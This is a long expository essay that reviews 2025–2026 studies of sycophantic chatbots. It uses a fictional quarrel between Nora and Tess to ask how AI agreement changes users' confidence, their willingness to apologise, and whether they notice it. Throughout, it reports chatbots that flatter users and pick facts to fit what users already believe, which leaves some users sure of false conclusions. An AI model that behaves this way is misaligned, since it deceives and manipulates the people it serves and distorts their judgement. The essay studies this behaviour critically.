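Each reply from a chatbot can change what a person writes next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such exchanges with an imaginary user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. They wanted to explain *delusional spiralling*, in which long chatbot conversations leave people convinced of outlandish beliefs.

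The simulated user starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question. In each round she states an opinion, picking each side with the probability she currently gives it. The bot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time. It reports one of them at random if it answers impartially, but if it answers sycophantically, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, true or not. She then updates her belief. The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

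Users almost never became convinced of a falsehood when the bot was impartial. This became significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when every reply was. A bot that made claims at random did less harm than the sycophantic one, so false information was only part of the problem. The rest came from the feedback between the user's opinion and the bot's replies.

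Two remedies reduced the effect but did not remove it. The first limited the bot to reporting true evidence, but it still misled users by selecting facts that suited them. The second made the user aware that the bot might be sycophantic, so she estimated how often it was from its replies. She did best against very sycophantic bots, because their sycophancy was easy to spot. When the team combined the remedies, the truthful bot misled the suspicious user more often than the lying bot did, presumably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

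The title's "ideal Bayesians" needs some qualification. The users who spiralled most often were those who believed the bot was impartial, the same mistake that took Nora to 90%. A user whose assumptions about the bot are correct is much safer. If she starts at even odds, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the kinds of bot she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining risk can be small, but point out that a tiny share of a billion users is still a lot of people. Their simulated user also cannot consult anyone except the bot.

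Some evidence from real conversations is consistent with a loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion (2026)* analysed chat logs from people with delusional beliefs, many of whom thought the chatbot was sentient. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. A better fit doesn't prove causation, and these people are not typical of people who ask for advice about a quarrel.

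### The number game

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a related idea on people. They start with a user who shares a hunch with a chatbot, which then generates examples as if the hunch were true. If she takes the examples for a fair sample of the world, she will grow increasingly confident in the hunch, even though they contain no new information about whether it is true. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that across many such users, the average belief in each hypothesis stays where it was before the chat, while individuals become surer, some of the truth and others of a mistake.

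In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone saw 2-4-6, made a guess, and then received two more examples from a version of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Many people would guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot then gives 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule, the person can't tell that the guess is wrong. They could tell from 2-8-14, which fits the rule but doesn't go up by two.

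| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, while random examples led to five times as many discoveries. But the difference between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, and more people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating.

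A fifth version of the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever. With it, 11.8% of participants found the rule, twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot. This difference may also be due to chance, but it suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery. If Nora writes that Tess was never a loyal friend, a chatbot could reply in a neutral tone with a list of things disloyal friends do. Nora would recognise some of them, much as people who guessed "up by two" recognised 8-10-12 as fitting their guess.

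### Where the calculation falls short

A likelihood ratio for "you were right" treats the whole reply as a single verdict, but replies also contain reasons. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how much those reasons can matter. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They stated which way they were leaning, and in some rounds they then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it moved choices away from people's leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average. More than 80% of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite.

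This is probably because even a lopsided reply can include a point the person hadn't thought of. A more sycophantic version weakened the effect, but it still didn't push people further in the direction they were leaning than no chat at all. This is good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot doesn't always entrench its users. The implications for Nora are less clear, because the tasks came with a full and neutral description, while her chatbot has only her own account.

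People also don't update as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing a brief AI recommendation. Once participants were about 62% sure that someone was over 21, a recommendation that agreed with them no longer raised their average belief. By Bayes' rule, even a likelihood ratio of 1.8 should have raised it from 62% to 74%. Recommendations that contradicted a strong belief moved people much more. These patterns held whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. If people treat chatbots the same way, agreement may inflate their confidence less than the calculation suggests, at least when the chatbot gives a verdict without reasons.

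A deeper objection is that there may be no fact for Nora to estimate. The people in the photographs had real ages, but as van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out, nobody has defined what a "correct" moral judgement is. Nora could instead ask a question that has an answer, such as whether most people who knew both sides would say she owes Tess an apology. The calculation then works, but its result depends on whose opinion counts. Two options may also be too few, since the odds of "right" against "wrong" don't describe the quarrel very well if Nora and Tess each behaved a little badly. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, "no one at fault" was the least stable verdict, and small changes to the story overturned it 54% of the time.

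Finally, Nora may not want evidence. Cheng, Yu and colleagues note that some people may turn to chatbots because they offer validation without the friction of talking to another person. If she only wants comfort, she can get it from a chatbot that comforts everybody, and the likelihood ratio doesn't matter. It matters again if she later uses the chatbot's words as evidence, for instance by telling a mutual friend that even the chatbot thought she was right.

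## What one agreeable conversation does to judgement

Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much a chatbot's agreement should change Nora's judgement. To measure how much agreement actually changes people's judgement, Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans, published in *Science* with their audit of eleven models. People who received an agreeable answer felt more in the right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, than people who received a disapproving one. The experiments leave little doubt about that difference, but it is much less clear how much of it comes from the agreement and how much from the disapproval.

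### Imagined quarrels

In the first experiment (study 2a), 804 people each read about one of four quarrels and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. The quarrels concerned relatives, shared living, parenting and social expectations. Cheng's team had adapted them from Reddit posts for which the forum blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not, though participants didn't know this.

The agreeable reply was the answer GPT-4o gave without being told to agree. Cheng and colleagues write in their preprint that GPT-4o then rewrote this answer to make the disapproving reply, keeping the style but reversing the verdict and using the arguments of the Reddit comment that blamed the poster. It also produced a warm version of each reply, with the same content but the tone of a close friend ("I'm here for you"). This made 16 replies, and each participant read one.

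Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and afterwards rated how far they had been in the right, from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again. The average of the three agreement ratings is the measure of willingness to repair.

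People who had read an agreeable reply rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right than people who had read a disapproving one (95% interval 1.75 to 2.39). They were also 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship (1.03 to 1.65). These gaps are very large for a scale that spans only six points. The exercise itself probably accounts for part of them. Participants had never met the relatives in the story, so they had only a short text and the AI's opinion of it to go on. Some participants may also have reported what the person in the story would conclude after such a reply, without being persuaded themselves.

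The warm style made no detectable difference to either result, so friendliness doesn't explain the effect. Tone did matter for *moral trust*, the belief that an adviser has integrity. The published coefficients suggest that agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was neutral and hardly at all when it was warm. The moral trust questions included whether the adviser was considerate and had goodwill, and a warm critic may already seem to have both qualities. The evidence for this difference is thin, because the interval only just excludes zero. But if it holds up, a chatbot that tells Nora she was wrong could keep more of her trust by saying so kindly, without weakening the message.

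### The same reply from a "human" or an "AI"

The second experiment (study 2b) gave 801 people the same four quarrels and the neutral-style replies. This time the team told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, though AI had written all of them. Agreement again made people feel more in the right, by 1.55 points (1.21 to 1.88), and less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.04 points (0.71 to 1.36).

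The label had no detectable effect on either judgement, but it clearly changed what people thought of the adviser. Those who believed they were reading an AI's reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower, and gave the adviser 0.56 points less *performance trust* (belief in its competence) and 1.09 points less moral trust. So people trusted the AI less but followed it about as much. Landes and colleagues found the same when they labelled moral advice as coming from ChatGPT or from a philosopher.

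"About as much" is approximate, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a label effect of a few tenths of a point. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, that a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" changed nothing they measured, but their participants presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

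An agreeable AI can make up for part of the trust it loses by being a machine. In these results, it would get slightly more performance trust than a disapproving human but about 0.4 points less moral trust. Myers and Everett found that agreement mattered much more for trust than whether the adviser was human. Agreement may have mattered less here because participants were imagining someone else's quarrel and had weaker views of their own for the adviser to agree with. Agreement also had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

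The messages that participants wrote to the other person are better evidence of what people might do. After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. This analysis was exploratory, and apologising to an imaginary relative is easy. But participants chose their own words, before anyone had asked them about apologies.

### Real quarrels

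The third experiment (study 3) is closest to Nora's situation. In it, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it live, over eight rounds, with one of two chatbots based on GPT-4o. The team instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

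More than half of the people who signed up didn't take part, because they had no conflict very similar to any of four examples. The examples were about relationship boundaries, getting involved in someone else's business, excluding someone and making someone uncomfortable. Tess, who told the guests about Nora's debts, might have qualified more easily than Nora. The researchers chose ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes, partly to spare participants distress and partly so that their opinions could change.

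Compared with people who had talked to the disapproving chatbot, those who had talked to the agreeable one rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). Judging by the width of those intervals, the effects are about 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.25, a random person from the agreeable group would be less willing to repair the relationship than a random person from the disapproving group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots' responses made no difference.

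The chatbot probably had this effect without advising anyone against apologising. Ibrahim and colleagues reused the agreeable chatbot's design in their warning-label experiment, where they instructed the chatbot not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. If the original instructions were similar, the chatbot's judgement of people's past actions was enough to change their intentions.

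The table gives the difference, in scale points, between agreeable and disapproving answers in all three experiments. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" label | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
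| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The step from 3 to 4 on the rating scale may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7, but the main conclusions also held in an analysis that used only the order of the ratings.

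The effects on judgement were smaller for real quarrels than for imagined ones. The experiments differed in too many ways to isolate a reason, but a plausible one is that people know their own quarrels better than any chatbot does and have often made up their minds about them.

News reports mostly used percentages. The Decoder, for example, wrote that a single interaction reduced willingness to apologise or resolve conflicts "by up to 28%". That figure is the 1.45-point gap between the raw averages in the first experiment, divided by the disapproving group's average rating. It doesn't mean that 28% fewer people would apologise. Such percentages also depend on where the scale starts. The same experiment's 62% increase in feeling right would have been about 89% if the scale had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, even though nobody's opinion would have changed.

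The headlines left out the averages, but we can still estimate them from the percentages. In the live chats, willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after agreement. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so even people who were told for eight rounds that they had acted reasonably still leaned slightly, on average, towards making amends.

Cheng and colleagues found similar effects after accounting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The averages can't establish that, because a one-point gap could mean that everybody moved by one point or that a third of people moved by three points and the rest ignored the chatbot.

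### Does agreement hide the other person?

Cheng's team suggests that agreeable replies affect people's judgement partly by drawing attention away from the other person. In an exploratory analysis, these replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and earlier research had linked self-focused thinking to less willingness to make amends. An agreeable chatbot would talk to Nora about her hurt and her right to stay away, but it might never mention what the missing reading was like for Tess.

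This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. A chatbot can hardly tell Nora that she wronged Tess without mentioning Tess, so the verdict and the attention to the other side tend to occur together. To separate them, researchers would need replies that agree with the user but still describe the other side, such as "You were right to stay away, though Tess probably kept looking at the door," and replies that disapprove without describing the other side.

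### Agreement or criticism?

The larger problem is the comparison. Let $A$, $C$ and $N$ be people's average ratings after talking to an agreeable, a critical and a neutral chatbot. The experiments measured the gap between the first two, which has two parts:

$$A - C = (A - N) + (N - C)$$

In the live chats, people's average rating of how much they felt in the right was about 5.2 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. Agreement may have raised the first rating, and criticism may have lowered the second. If a neutral chatbot would have left people at 5.1, nearly all of the gap comes from criticism, but if it would have left them at 4.3, nearly all of it comes from agreement. The *Science* experiments had no neutral chatbot, and their main results compare ratings people gave after hearing from the AI, so they can't separate the two effects.

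Without knowing where people started, we can't tell much from the group averages about whether agreement or criticism changed their judgement. Across all three experiments, feeling in the right ended up between 5.1 and 5.3 in the agreeable groups and ranged from 3.3 to 4.2 in the critical groups, which might suggest that criticism caused the difference. But willingness to repair shows the reverse pattern, with the critical groups all close to 5 and the agreeable groups ranging from 3.7 to 4.4.

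Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval. This makes the effect of neutrality hard to test. If people hear "there are two sides to this" as "you were fine", a neutral chatbot should affect them in much the same way as an agreeable one, and most of the measured difference would come from criticism. A developer who wanted more people to apologise would then need a chatbot that sometimes disagrees, because one that merely stopped agreeing would change little.

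Other experiments also suggest that criticism has an effect of its own. In the study by Teng and colleagues, both chatbots that argued for strictness and chatbots that argued for leniency shifted people's moral ratings, although part of that shift may have been drift towards the middle of the scale. People's views on how much punishment the acts deserved did not change, so a shift in moral judgement needn't affect every decision that seems to follow from it. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues on guessing ages from photographs, contradiction moved people with strong beliefs much more than agreement did.

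### The comparison with a neutral chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one to isolate the effect of agreement. Language models lean towards agreement even without instructions to agree, so producing the neutral replies took two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instructions about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any remaining validating or affirming language.

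In another preregistered study, with 1,099 people, the team tested whether discussing a conflict with the agreeable chatbot gives people a worse view of the other person. A single conversation with it did not increase blame towards the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with a conversation with the neutral chatbot.

This counts against the explanation Cheng's team proposed. If agreement worked by hiding the other person's side, perspective-taking should have fallen. The agreeable chatbot's advice in the same team's three-week study was more self-focused than the neutral chatbot's, so the replies do seem to differ in the way Cheng's team described. But in the one-conversation study, at least, people didn't consider the other person's side any less.

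It doesn't overturn the *Science* results, however, because blame and perspective-taking differ from feeling in the right and being willing to apologise. Nora could blame Tess no more than before, understand how Tess felt, and still decide that she had nothing to apologise for. The team could also have missed a small increase. If it divided its participants evenly between the two chatbots, it would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but it would have missed one of 0.1 more often than not.

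One agreeable conversation did have other effects. In a study of 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants rated the agreeable chatbot higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next ($d$ = 0.39), although no such difference in certainty appeared in the three-week study. In another study, of 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough ($d$ = 0.26). If Nora thinks she has talked the quarrel through, she may not ring the mutual friend who could tell her how Tess felt, even if her opinion of Tess hasn't changed.

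### What would Nora have heard otherwise?

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann raise the same objection to the *Science* experiments in a footnote. They point out that comparing a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one doesn't reveal the effect of using AI rather than deciding without it. In their own experiment, they used a no-chat comparison group and found that sycophantic advice didn't entrench people's leanings. They also summarise work by Rathje and colleagues on four political issues, where standard models didn't affect attitudes, but models told to be explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes did.

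The right comparison for Nora depends on what she would have done instead of using the agreeable chatbot. If she would have used one that told her she was wrong, the *Science* experiments estimate how much worse off the agreeable one leaves her. If she would have used one that set out both sides, the neutral comparison is the relevant one. If she would have thought it over alone, she needs a comparison with no chat, which measures the conversation's whole effect, including the effect of any useful arguments the chatbot supplies. None of these experiments compared using the chatbot with talking to someone like her sister.

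The critical reply was also easier to justify in the imagined quarrels than in the real ones, because it matched the forum's verdict. It was arguably the answer people deserved, so the comparison shows what they lost by being flattered instead. The live chats had no such verdict, and the critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove of everyone, whoever was at fault, which made it as biased as the agreeable one. Some participants had surely behaved reasonably. For them the agreeable chatbot was right, and becoming more willing to apologise after talking to the critic would be a harm.

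Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that AI advice doesn't, by default, give people "tough love". The critical chatbot gave a crude version of tough love, since a good friend is tough only when there is a reason to be. The agreeable chatbot was more realistic, and Cheng's team checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

The trust results depend on the comparison too. People may have preferred the agreeable chatbot because they like agreement, or because they dislike hearing for eight rounds that their conduct was unacceptable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic made people rate it as less useful and less enjoyable. Users apparently prefer agreement to condemnation but don't want as much agreement as possible. Perhaps more surprisingly, participants gave the critical chatbot only 0.45 points less moral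 trust than the one that took their side.

### From ratings to apologies

Even with a perfect comparison, the experiments would measure only intentions. Participants in the live chats gave their ratings straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised to anyone. An intention to apologise may fade by the next morning, and so may the effect of a chatbot that discouraged apologising. On the repair questions, more willingness also counts as better, but for someone whose partner bullies her, agreeing less with "I should change certain aspects of myself" could be healthy.

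The four imagined quarrels are a narrow base for general conclusions. The team chose them because GPT-4o and the forum disagreed about them, so somebody could presumably argue either side. Hundreds of people read each quarrel, but there was only one agreeable reply in the neutral style per quarrel, and different replies might have been more or less persuasive. The real conflicts in the live chats were much more varied, which is a good reason to give the live-chat figures more weight.

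All the participants were fluent English speakers in the United States, and norms about apologising differ between countries. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain wanted the results tested in more diverse samples and broader contexts of use.

### The replies in *Science*

The best-known published criticism concerns the comparison between chatbots and people. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments show that how developers train models affects how people behave. But he doubts that highly rated online comments and expert answers represent the advice someone would get from the people they would really ask, because humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

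This is a fair point about the audit, since Nora's sister might well take her side as readily as a chatbot would. In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because many people see AI as a neutral source. They leave open whether close friends would differ more or less from the chatbots.

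The objection weakens the experiments less, because agreement from a sister might affect Nora's judgement in the same way. Labelling the replies "human" did not detectably change the effect, although a stranger who writes a reply is very different from a sister.

Meng and Cheng's team agree that researchers should separate the effects of emotional validation from those of perceived authority. Cheng's team points to the experiment on style as a start, because it separated agreement from a warm manner. But emotional validation differs from warmth of manner, since a chatbot can validate someone's feelings even in a flat tone. The warm replies had the same content as the neutral ones, so the experiment can't show how comforting someone without endorsing their decision would affect them.

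Alongside the paper, *Science* published a more supportive commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), by the social psychologist Anat Perry. She takes the findings as evidence that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements and behaviour. She told Scientific American that the flattering remarks make "us feel good". The friction she defends is the disagreement and discomfort of dealing with other people, which can teach a person how their behaviour affects others.

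"Distorts" is too strong a word for what the experiments showed, at least for the live chats, where nobody knew what an undistorted judgement would have been. But Perry's defence of friction doesn't depend on agreement being the cause of the gap. If most of the gap came from criticism, it would mean that a few minutes of disagreement, even from a machine that people trusted somewhat less, made them readier to apologise. Nora would then lose something by using an agreeable chatbot even if its agreement had no effect on her, because she would miss the objection that might have changed her mind.

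## Whether people notice excessive agreement

A chatbot that agrees too readily would do Nora less harm if she could tell when it was doing so. Press reports on the *Science* experiments suggested that people can't tell, yet ChatGPT's users have complained at length about its flattery. Both can be correct, because "noticing" covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others.

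Nora might notice *flattery* from its tone alone, for example if the reply opens by calling her message brave and thoughtful. *Detection* is harder because she has to tell warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. She would have to object to "You were right to stay away" if she owed Tess an apology, and accept it if she didn't. She might also notice *influence*, by realising that she was 60% sure of herself before the chat and is 90% sure now.

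A user could laugh at a chatbot's compliments and still believe its judgment. Even if she decided that it had been too generous, she might not realise that it had made her more confident in herself.

### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists measure how well people tell two things apart with *signal detection theory*. Imagine that a chatbot tells 200 people they were right, and that 100 of them really were. Each person then says whether the chatbot agreed too readily. An objection to undeserved agreement is a *hit*, and an objection to deserved agreement is a *false alarm*. The measure of discernment, called *d′* ("d prime"), compares the two rates:

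$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(60\%)$ is 0.25 and $z(80\%)$ is 0.84. Someone who objects equally often to both kinds of agreement has a d′ of 0, whether they object rarely or often. The table compares three invented people.

| Person | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Correct judgements |
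|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 60% |
| Trusting | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 80% |

The suspicious person and the trusting one both judge 60% of the replies correctly. The suspicious person may seem much harder to fool because she catches far more undeserved agreement, but she also rejects most of the agreement that people deserved, so she is barely better at telling the two kinds apart.

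The theory assumes that each reply gives a person some impression of how excessive its agreement is, and that she objects if the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Suspicion lowers that threshold, while discernment depends on how much her impressions of deserved and undeserved agreement differ. A headline about flattering chatbots could easily lower Nora's threshold without making her more discerning. She would then dismiss the chatbot's support even when she had earned it.

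A study of detection therefore needs some cases where agreement is deserved and some where it isn't, and the researchers need to know which are which. That is difficult with real quarrels. Even if Nora were perfectly discerning, she would miss some undeserved agreement because she doesn't know everything Tess knows. Most of the research from 2025 and 2026 relies on indirect evidence, such as how objective people think a chatbot is or whether they mention flattery when they describe it.

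### Were the two AIs "equally objective"?

The most widely reported evidence that people miss excessive agreement concerns *perceived objectivity*, which is how impartial a person judges an adviser to be. According to Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants in the *Science* experiments reported that the agreeable and disapproving AIs were objective "at the same rate", which suggested that users could not tell when an AI was too agreeable. Fortune (2026) also reported that the objectivity ratings were about the same.

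The figures behind this claim in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues come from a few sentences each participant wrote about their impression of the AI after receiving its advice, not from ratings. GPT-4o labelled whether each text described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased. It found such a description in 7% of texts about the agreeable AI and 8% of texts about the disapproving one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers call this a limited exploratory analysis because it leaves out everyone who thought the AI was objective but didn't write so.

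Another reason the analysis is weak evidence about detection is that GPT-4o counted praise of the AI's objectivity but not complaints about bias. A participant who wrote "It only told me what I wanted to hear" would have been put in the same category as one who wrote about something else. The remaining 93% of the agreeable group could therefore include many people who noticed the AI's excessive agreement.

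Even equal ratings in the live chats wouldn't have shown that participants failed to notice excessive agreement. Both chatbots had instructions to take a side whatever the user had done, so a participant who judged them perfectly would have rated both equally low. The imagined quarrels are a fairer test because only the disapproving reply matched the Reddit forum's verdict.

Some participants seem to have mistaken agreement for impartiality. They called the agreeable AI "fair", or said it gave an "honest assessment" and guidance "free from bias". According to the *Science* paper, participants often used such words, but the preprint's count suggests that only about one in fourteen did. A few of those who discussed their own conflicts may have behaved well, and so been right to call the assessment honest.

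Cheng and colleagues collected ratings of objectivity in the experiment that labelled replies as "human" or "AI". Among people who considered the adviser more objective, agreement had a larger effect on both feeling in the right (an interaction coefficient of 0.72) and willingness to repair the relationship (−0.52). In their July 2026 letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis quotes, the researchers take this as evidence that perceived objectivity makes sycophancy "more pernicious".

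That may be so, but the team didn't assign perceptions of objectivity at random. People persuaded by the reply may have called the adviser objective because they now agreed with it. Criticism could also account for part of the result. If people listen more to advisers they consider impartial, a critic who seemed objective would make them more willing to apologise, which would widen the gap between the two groups. Giving more weight to an impartial adviser is usually sensible. It becomes a problem when the adviser only seems impartial, and the published coefficients can't show how often that happened.

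### Bias that people see and bias that they miss

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people judge bias unevenly. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants gave their views on issues such as gun control and said how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot told to validate their beliefs, one told to challenge them, or one without special instructions.

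Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although a chatbot told to support whatever the user believes is no more impartial than one told to oppose it. People evidently noticed bias readily when it went against their views, but missed it when it supported them.

Part of this asymmetry may be reasonable. If someone has good grounds for thinking that gun control saves lives, a list of facts in its favour will look accurate to her, and a list against it will look selective. To judge whether an account is slanted, she has to compare it with what she believes is true, and the chatbot is agreeing with those beliefs. Nora has the same difficulty. If she is certain that Tess betrayed her, she will take a chatbot's agreement as a plain description of what happened.

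The experiments also found that validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but only the one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme and more certain. This fits the number game described earlier, where the chatbot's choice of examples seemed to do more harm than its flattery. People who rely on tone as a warning could therefore miss the more harmful influence. Nora could ignore every compliment and still come away surer of herself because the chatbot mentioned only Tess's faults.

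### Students with one agreeable chatbot and one frank one

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how often people notice excessive agreement. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The frank chatbot was also polite. In the researchers' example, it said "Great idea" before pointing out the misconceptions, so students couldn't identify the agreeable chatbot by praise alone.

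Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their work with the frank chatbot. With the agreeable one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

Afterwards, an interviewer asked whether the students had noticed any differences between the chatbots, without hinting that there were any. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or tone, and twelve noticed none. Students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

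In their introduction, Bo and colleagues write that 71% of the students detected no differences, but that figure includes five who noticed something else. The 29% who noticed the sycophancy were only seven of 24 students, so the share among similar students could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

Students may have noticed more than they said in the interview, because they had to come up with the description themselves after concentrating on code. In the questionnaires, they rated the frank chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas and thought they had improved the program more with its help. They had noticed some of the difference, but several attributed it to their own behaviour. One thought the work with the agreeable chatbot had gone worse because their questions were poorly informed. Another thought that chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions weren't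 open-ended enough. Nora might reason the same way and conclude that the chatbot hadn't mentioned Tess's feelings because she hadn't asked about them.

The study reports no false alarm rate to go with the 29%. Students weren't asked to identify when the agreeable chatbot was right to agree with them, so a student who called it a yes-man may have recognized excessive agreement or may just have been suspicious.

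Later in the interview, when the conversation turned to chatbots in everyday life, twelve students described ones that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Eight of the twelve had not mentioned anything like sycophancy when they compared the two chatbots they had just used. They knew from experience that chatbots do this, but didn't recognise it while they were absorbed in a problem of their own. One student said that when you're "stuck in your head", you will follow the same path and not notice.

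Excessive agreement could be easier or harder to notice in a quarrel than in debugging. Nora has nothing like the scores that showed the students how well their program worked. But she has known Tess since school, whereas the students were new to machine learning, and one of them remarked that wrong information is easy to spot in a field one knows well. People in a quarrel also have a stake in the outcome, though, and Nora would rather not think about the phone calls even though she knows about them.

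### When people do notice

People can notice that a chatbot supports them. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants didn't know whether they had the agreeable, neutral or challenging version of the chatbot. At the end, they rated how much it had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched how each version was meant to come across.

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and picked one to keep using. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who picked the agreeable one to say their choice gave the most objective advice. So some people do associate objectivity with being challenged. But this comparison is between people who had already chosen differently, and it doesn't show how objective each person thought the other two chatbots were.

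Calling a chatbot validating is also different from calling it too validating. If Nora had done nothing wrong, she could give a fair answer the highest rating for validation.

People also notice sycophancy when they read somebody else's conversation. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani and colleagues showed participants a conversation between another person and a chatbot instructed either to flatter and agree or to challenge. Participants rated statements such as "Showed excessive flattery" and "Questioned A's assumptions", where A was the user. The flattering chatbots scored higher on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. But participants didn't need to consider whether the user deserved support to tell a chatbot that praised everything from one that argued back, so a test of detection would need to include a chatbot that agreed for good reason.

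Compliments sometimes help people notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them too readily. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced view. It kept that view with half of the participants, and with the other half it shifted towards each person's opinion. Within each half, it complimented some participants and kept a neutral tone with the rest.

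When the chatbot shifted towards the participant's opinion, it seemed less authentic and lost trust if it was complimentary, but seemed more authentic and gained trust if it was neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal as sincere but begin to suspect a strategy when they see several together. A similar but weaker pattern appeared in the first *Science* experiment, where agreement raised moral trust mainly when the reply was neutral in style rather than warm.

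Participants seem to have used flattery to judge whether the agreement was genuine, but it is a poor clue because the neutral chatbot gave way to their opinions just as the complimentary one did. If a developer removed the compliments in response to complaints about gushing, the chatbot could agree as much as before and be trusted more. However, Sun and Wang didn't directly measure whether participants noticed excessive agreement. They asked whether the chatbot seemed authentic, and their topic, the future of self-driving cars, has no settled answer that would show whether the agreement was deserved.

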